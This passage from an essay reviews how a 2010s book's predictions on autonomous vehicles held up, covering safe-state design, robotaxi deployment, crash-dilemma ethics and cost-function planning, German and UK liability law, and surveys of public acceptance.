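Daimler's forecast of slow early progress was still sensible, because replacing a country's cars takes decades even after a technology works. It predicted 23 percent fewer collisions by 2040, while TRL's *Automated Driving Systems* cites a prediction of 80 percent by the consultancy KPMG. But Daimler's researchers may have been wrong about where the benefits would come first. They expected intersections to account for a growing share of the remaining accidents up to 2060, yet one of Waymo's largest reductions in crashes has been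 at intersections.

Using a German accident database, Winkle attributed 93.5 percent of accidents to human error and only 0.7 percent to technical failure. He warned that, although full automation would reduce the number of accidents, technical faults would cause a larger share of them and attract more public attention. A 2023 crash in San Francisco supported this warning.

### The safe state on real streets

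In his chapter of the German edition, *Sicherheitskonzept für autonome Fahrzeuge*, Andreas Reschka defined a safe state for a driverless car as one in which the risk to passengers and other road users is acceptable, both now and in the near future. He objected to the common term "risk-minimal state" because the least risky option available may still be too dangerous.

To meet this definition, a car has to detect every relevant object around it, infer what the moving ones intend to do, and determine what the law allows and how well its own systems are working. It then has to estimate, for each action it could take, how likely each person is to be harmed and how badly. Reschka knew of no technical solution. Earlier projects had used simpler rules. One in Lower Saxony in 1998 had a graded set of responses, from driving home slowly for maintenance, through parking in the next free space, to full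 emergency braking. Reschka concluded that simply stopping would not be enough on public roads. He cited a Nevada regulation that required a car to be able to leave moving traffic and stop at the roadside at any time.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

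Cruise's car pulled over to reach a safe state, which would have been reasonable after an ordinary side impact. With a person under the car, the only acceptable action was to stay still. The crash supports Reschka's view that whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on the situation. It also exposes a weakness in the engineering he surveyed, where most of the safety functions detected broken components or handed control to a human. Cruise's car misidentified what had happened, and hardware monitoring won't necessarily detect that kind of error.

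Robotaxis have also failed in the opposite way, by stopping and staying put. In August 2023 about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded during a music festival. During a large power cut there in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. Waymo had programmed them to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer.

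These incidents confirm Reschka's warning that stopping isn't enough, though his analysis deals only with a single vehicle. One car stopped on a quiet street may well be an acceptable risk, but dozens stopping at once for the same reason can delay fire engines and ambulances across a district, and no car can detect that risk from its own surroundings.

### Which vehicles came first

Sven Beiker, then at Stanford, described three routes to automated driving in his chapter. On the evolutionary route, established carmakers keep improving driver assistance until the driver is no longer needed. On the revolutionary route, technology companies go straight to driverless vehicles in a limited area. On the transformative route, start-ups and local operators run slow shuttles in places such as shopping malls, amusement parks and city districts. Beiker expected the shuttles to arrive first, then the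 technology companies' vehicles, and the carmakers' last.

Beiker was right about driverless taxis. Technology companies had revealed little about their plans in 2014 and 2015, but he thought they could plausibly compete with taxis and that local driverless taxi services might exist by the end of the decade. Waymo opened its driverless service around Phoenix to the public in October 2020. He also predicted that a service confined to one neighbourhood could grow rapidly, as Waymo's did.

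Many cities tried the shuttles, usually with an attendant on board, but few of the trials led to a lasting driverless service, and the French manufacturer Navya went into receivership in 2023. Low speeds and short routes made the engineering easier, as Beiker had said, but they also made the vehicles less useful. In *Deployment of Automated Driving*, a later study of the San Francisco Bay Area, Beiker again expected shuttles to come first and put automated highway driving some 20 years away, but Waymo began taking passengers on motorways in November 2025.

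The book's four use cases have fared very differently. The nearest product to the motorway pilot is Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away from the road in certain motorway conditions. It went on sale in Germany in 2022 and in late 2023 became the first system of its kind available to American buyers, according to Kittelson's *Level 3 Automation Is Here*. The first version worked only up to 60 km/h; EVKX's *The Road Ahead for Automated Driving* lists a later German approval for 95 km/h. Drive Pilot falls short of the book's full automation because it is Level 3 on the industry's scale, so the driver must be ready to take over when asked. In January 2026 the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving it out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs.

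Automated valet parking arrived in a narrow form. In November 2022 German authorities approved a system by Mercedes and Bosch for one car park at Stuttgart airport, where suitably equipped cars park themselves with nobody inside. Bosch's sensors in the building do much of the perception, monitoring the route and sending the car the information it needs. This makes the task easier, but each new car park has to be equipped before it can offer the service.

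Full automation with an available driver, meaning a private car that drives itself on most of the road network without supervision, hasn't become an ordinary product. In a dossier for the nexus Institut in Berlin, Laura Drechsel and Volkan Sayman (2026) report that Level 3 functions in Germany are available mainly in expensive cars, and that Level 4 vehicles, which need no human fallback within a defined area, operate mostly in pilot projects. They blame missing business models, high costs, uncertain regulation and poor infrastructure more than the technology.

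The vehicle on demand, the most ambitious of the four, has become the most successful. It succeeded because operators gave up the idea of driving everywhere and keep their robotaxis inside areas they have mapped and prepared. Even this version is still at the trial stage in Germany, where the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA and Berlin's public transport company have been testing autonomous shuttles in the north-west of Berlin since October 2025.

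## Which of its claims about ethics, liability and acceptance held up?

In 2021 the German parliament allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas and set a rule for unavoidable crashes. The book's ethicists had wanted the question of such crashes settled in advance, and in one sense the law did that, although everyday driving decisions have mattered more in practice. The lawyers' predictions were mostly right. The public opinion researchers found ambivalence about driverless cars, which persists at least among people who have never ridden in one.

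### Deciding before the crash

A driverless car can't always avoid harm by braking. On a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, a sudden stop may cause a worse crash than steering round the obstacle. Handing control to a human often takes too long. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, cites simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to grasp their surroundings, while a typical accident leaves one or two seconds to react. Sometimes every option leads to a crash, so the software has to choose among them, which Lin compares to choosing a target.

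In one of Lin's cases, a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a program that minimises harm will steer towards that rider, who is then worse off for having been careful. In another case, a school bus with 28 children comes round a bend on a cliff road, partly in the car's lane. Including the bus driver and the car's owner, 30 people are at risk. If each has a one in three chance of dying in the collision, the expected number of deaths is ten. Driving off the cliff would kill only the owner, so a program that minimises deaths would do that. Lin accepts that a human driver might make the same choice, but objects to a machine making it for someone who never knew it was possible.

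Lin offers no final answers to these cases. Prosecutors rarely charge a driver who swerves badly in a panic. Programmers don't work under that time pressure, so Lin thinks they should make a better decision and explain it to the public beforehand.

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, show how such a decision could become software. A control program compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. For a car that should follow its lane smoothly, the cost can be

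J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

where e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights that the engineers choose. A larger C₂ gives gentler steering and a less exact path. Gerdes and Thornton compare this to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results.

A duty instead becomes a constraint, which rules out a path however low its penalty. Engineers could make the penalty for hitting a pedestrian a million times that for jerky steering, but such extreme weights can make the calculation unstable. Gerdes and Thornton propose three constraints in order of priority: don't hit pedestrians or cyclists, don't hit other vehicles, and don't hit anything else. If every available path breaks one of them, the program converts the constraints into very high penalties, highest for pedestrians and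 cyclists, and chooses the path with the lowest total. The car has to recognise what kind of object is in front of it, but needn't estimate how badly anyone would be hurt, which it can't do reliably from its sensor data.

Their main example is a car that finds its lane blocked on a two-lane road with a shoulder. If the lane markings are constraints, the car stops and becomes an obstacle itself. If crossing them only carries a penalty, it can go round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 100 for waiting, 60 for using the shoulder, and, for crossing the centre line, 20 where overtaking is allowed and 500 where it isn't. The car then passes on the left in an overtaking zone and uses the shoulder elsewhere. When another car is coming the other way, passing on the left would break the second constraint, so the car rules it out despite its low penalty and takes the shoulder.

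Nobody dies in this example, and many critics of dilemma ethics think such cases deserve more attention than dilemmas involving cliffs and school buses. They argue that real dilemmas are very rare and that a well-designed car avoids most of them by driving sensibly beforehand. Bryant Walker Smith, an American legal scholar, supports the second point with a calculation in his chapter on regulation. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 2.1 seconds to cross a parking lane 3 metres wide. A human driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time from about 20 km/h. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop from about 40 km/h. If it stays below that speed and detects the pedestrian stepping off the kerb, it does not have to choose whom to hit. Smith thought that lower speeds would resolve some dilemmas, though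 not all.

Robotaxis have had this ordinary kind of trouble with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past buses stopped for children.

Lin doesn't dispute that his cases are rare. He compares them to sending spiders into space to learn how gravity affects their webs, an experiment nobody rejects on the grounds that spiders don't live there. This is a fair defence of thought experiments for finding out what people value, but it doesn't show how much of an engineer's time they deserve. His less famous example of a deer on the road gives him a better reply. He cites an estimate that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. When a car meets one, its software has to weigh braking against swerving into a ditch or the opposite lane, and each weight is a judgment about how much someone's safety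 counts. Lin could say the same of Smith's parking lane, where somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable to protect a pedestrian who probably won't step out.

German lawmakers took something from both sides in the 2021 Act. The vehicle must have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If it can't avoid harming one of two legally protected interests, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If it will endanger human lives either way, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. This rule settles Lin's case of the young girl and the elderly woman as he expected, since he had doubted that German law would let a company build a car that chose by age. The school bus case remains open because the clause doesn't address whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several, a question on which the ethics commission had not fully agreed.

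The Act also requires a technical supervisor, a person who monitors the vehicle remotely and can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. The role is meant for situations like the blocked lane, since no supervisor could step in during the last second before a crash. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe state, suggest a way round and wait for the supervisor's approval. Gerdes and Thornton had wanted software to weigh traffic rules against other goals, as human drivers do, but German law makes the rules binding on the software and leaves exceptions to a human.

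Gerdes's later work moved towards everyday driving. Stanford University's *Ethical Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* page lists a 2018 paper that he and Thornton wrote with three colleagues on designing a motion planner around human values. Their test case was a pedestrian crossing that the car can't fully see. In a later project with Ford, Gerdes argued that traffic law already resolves much of the dilemma debate. In his view, a car owes care to everyone on the road. If someone else breaks the rules and endangers the car, it may cross a lane line to escape, but it may not endanger a third person in doing so. Lin's dilemmas influenced one clause of German law, while the method of costs and constraints suits the decisions a car makes all day.

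### Who pays, and who answers for it

German law already had most of what it needed to compensate victims, as Gasser argued in *Fundamental and special legal questions for autonomous vehicles*. A vehicle's keeper, who runs it and pays for its upkeep, is liable for the damage it does whether or not anyone was at fault. This liability covers technical failures, including wrong decisions by software. The rest of traffic law assumed a human driver. Gasser thought that parliament itself would probably have to decide whether to let machines drive, because their errors could kill people and the constitution protects life. He also saw a need for data recorders, because passengers who weren't watching the road make poor witnesses and drivers might blame the car for their own mistakes.

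Germany's parliament legislated in 2017 for cars whose driver must be ready to take over, and in 2021 for cars with no driver. It kept keeper liability and doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries to 10 million euros. The 2017 law requires a record of when control passes between human and machine, and the 2021 Act requires a record of accidents, near misses and interventions by the technical supervisor. Gasser was right on all these points, though he took part in the debate he was forecasting. His chapter does not mention the technical supervisor, whom the keeper must provide and insure.

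He also noticed that traffic offences presuppose a human offender. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to fine. Since July 2026 a state law has let officers send a notice to the company instead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers this more fully. A company must stand behind each authorised vehicle and faces penalties if the vehicle drives badly, while the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Under a separate 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The British government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

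How much manufacturers should pay was harder to predict. Gasser saw that once the driver has no role, courts might treat almost any crash the car causes as evidence of a defect. He doubted this was right, since some accidents result from the speeds and the mixture of road users that society accepts. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, moves partly in the direction he described. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for faults in later updates. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one, provided the victim shows it is likely, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel*, a Mondaq trade article, describes the same shift extending to component suppliers and technology companies, with new duties for owners as well.

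The American chapters disagreed about how much product liability threatened the industry. Stephen Wu, a lawyer, called it one of the industry's greatest challenges, if not the greatest, because of jurors' anger. He cited the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end crash. The jury learned that Ford had decided against an 11-dollar part after comparing its cost with the value of the lives it would save, and awarded 125 million dollars in punitive damages, which a court later cut to 3.5 million. Wu advised manufacturers to exceed minimum standards and keep good records so they could show a jury that they had taken safety seriously. Smith expected manufacturers to continue to manage their liability successfully, and thought uncertainty was a bigger obstacle than the actual sums.

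In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami gave both of them some support. Six years earlier, a Tesla driver in Florida dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while using Autopilot with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury held Tesla one third responsible, for a defective design and inadequate warnings, and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and the following month it settled two other Autopilot cases. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

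The jury heard that Tesla had failed to produce important data from the crash, which an expert for the victims then recovered from the car's computer. This clearly illustrates Wu's advice on records. The verdict of 243 million dollars was about a quarter of one percent of Tesla's 2024 revenue, which fits Smith's view that a large manufacturer can survive such losses.

We can learn little about driverless cars from the case, because Autopilot is driver assistance. The driver had to watch the road and bore two thirds of the blame. The dispute was about whether Tesla had let drivers trust the system too much and use it where it wasn't suitable. A robotaxi has no inattentive driver to share the blame, and often one company develops the software, runs the fleet and is responsible for the crash. This comes close to what Smith called enterprise liability, in which a manufacturer pays for all the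 harm its products do. He had presented it as a thought experiment that no legislature was likely to adopt. Robotaxi companies have taken on much of this liability by choosing this business.

Wu warns in *AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management*, an extract from a later book, that one defect or cyberattack could affect every vehicle in a large fleet at once and cause accidents across a whole country. No court has yet dealt with such a case.

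### What people thought, and who had to live with it

Eva Fraedrich and Barbara Lenz had no robotaxi passengers to interview, so they studied 827 reader comments on 16 articles from German and American news sites, most of them about California's decision in September 2012 to allow Google's cars on its roads. They divided the comments into 1,421 coded statements and sorted these into nearly 60 categories. They compared readers of German mass media, American mass media, and Heise, a German technology site.

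Commenters liked the technology better in general than for themselves. Of the features and consequences they mentioned, 71 percent were positive in the German mass media, 70 percent on Heise and 61 percent in the American media. But more than two thirds of their statements about their own attitude to autonomous driving were ambivalent or negative. Americans wrote more about freedom, control and the fun of driving, and 79 percent of their statements on using and owning cars accompanied a rejection of the technology, compared with 43 percent in the German mass media and 25 percent on Heise. German readers worried more about liability. Of those who commented on it in the mass media, 58 percent thought that owners would be liable as well as manufacturers, which is what German law now provides.

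People who comment on news articles aren't a representative sample, and Fraedrich and Lenz called the study exploratory. They also pointed out that nobody in the public debate made clear which kind of vehicle they meant. In a second chapter they considered why people drive and own cars, as well as the book's four use cases. They and two colleagues then did a separate German study organised by use case, *User Perspectives on Autonomous Driving* (Fraedrich, Cyganski and colleagues, 2016). This was a sensible correction, because someone who would let an empty car park itself may still refuse to sleep while a car drives them on the motorway.

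Surveys a decade later found much the same caution. The American motoring association AAA reported in early 2025 that 61 percent of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 68 percent in 2023, and only 13 percent would trust one. Drechsel and Sayman report that in Germany, doubts about safety and reliability and worries about losing control still shape how people see the technology. The commenters of 2012 raised the same concerns.

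In 2025 the market research firm J.D. Power found that about three quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully automated vehicles, compared with about a fifth of the general public. Some of this gap must come from self-selection, since nervous people are less likely to order a robotaxi. But support for robotaxis has also grown in San Francisco, where everyone sees the cars daily, from 44 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in 2025 in polls by the advocacy group GrowSF.

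These figures support Dickmanns's objection that the acceptance chapters rested on second-hand impressions. He quoted their finding that people had little trust in the technology, no concrete idea of what it could do and no idea who would take responsibility for damage. He thought this showed that the research had been premature. Fraedrich and Lenz had themselves warned that attitudes to something people have hardly encountered may have limited validity. The comments of 2012 were a poor guide to how passengers would feel, but they remain a good record of what manufacturers and governments have to explain to people who haven't ridden in a robotaxi, who are still the majority.

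Armin Grunwald's chapter helps explain why good experiences on board don't guarantee public acceptance. He examined how risks and benefits differ between groups, and rejected the idea that people will accept automated cars simply because they crash less. Passengers choose the risk and get a ride in return, while pedestrians on the same street are exposed to it without choosing. Carmakers may profit or may lose their investment. Grunwald also considered privacy and the systemic risks of relying on software.

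Public disputes since then have often been about similar issues. In October 2025 a Waymo robotaxi killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District, and a city supervisor called for local voters to have a say over robotaxis. In Boston that year, the Teamsters union backed a proposal to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. Its members drive for a living, and making the vehicles safer wouldn't protect their jobs.
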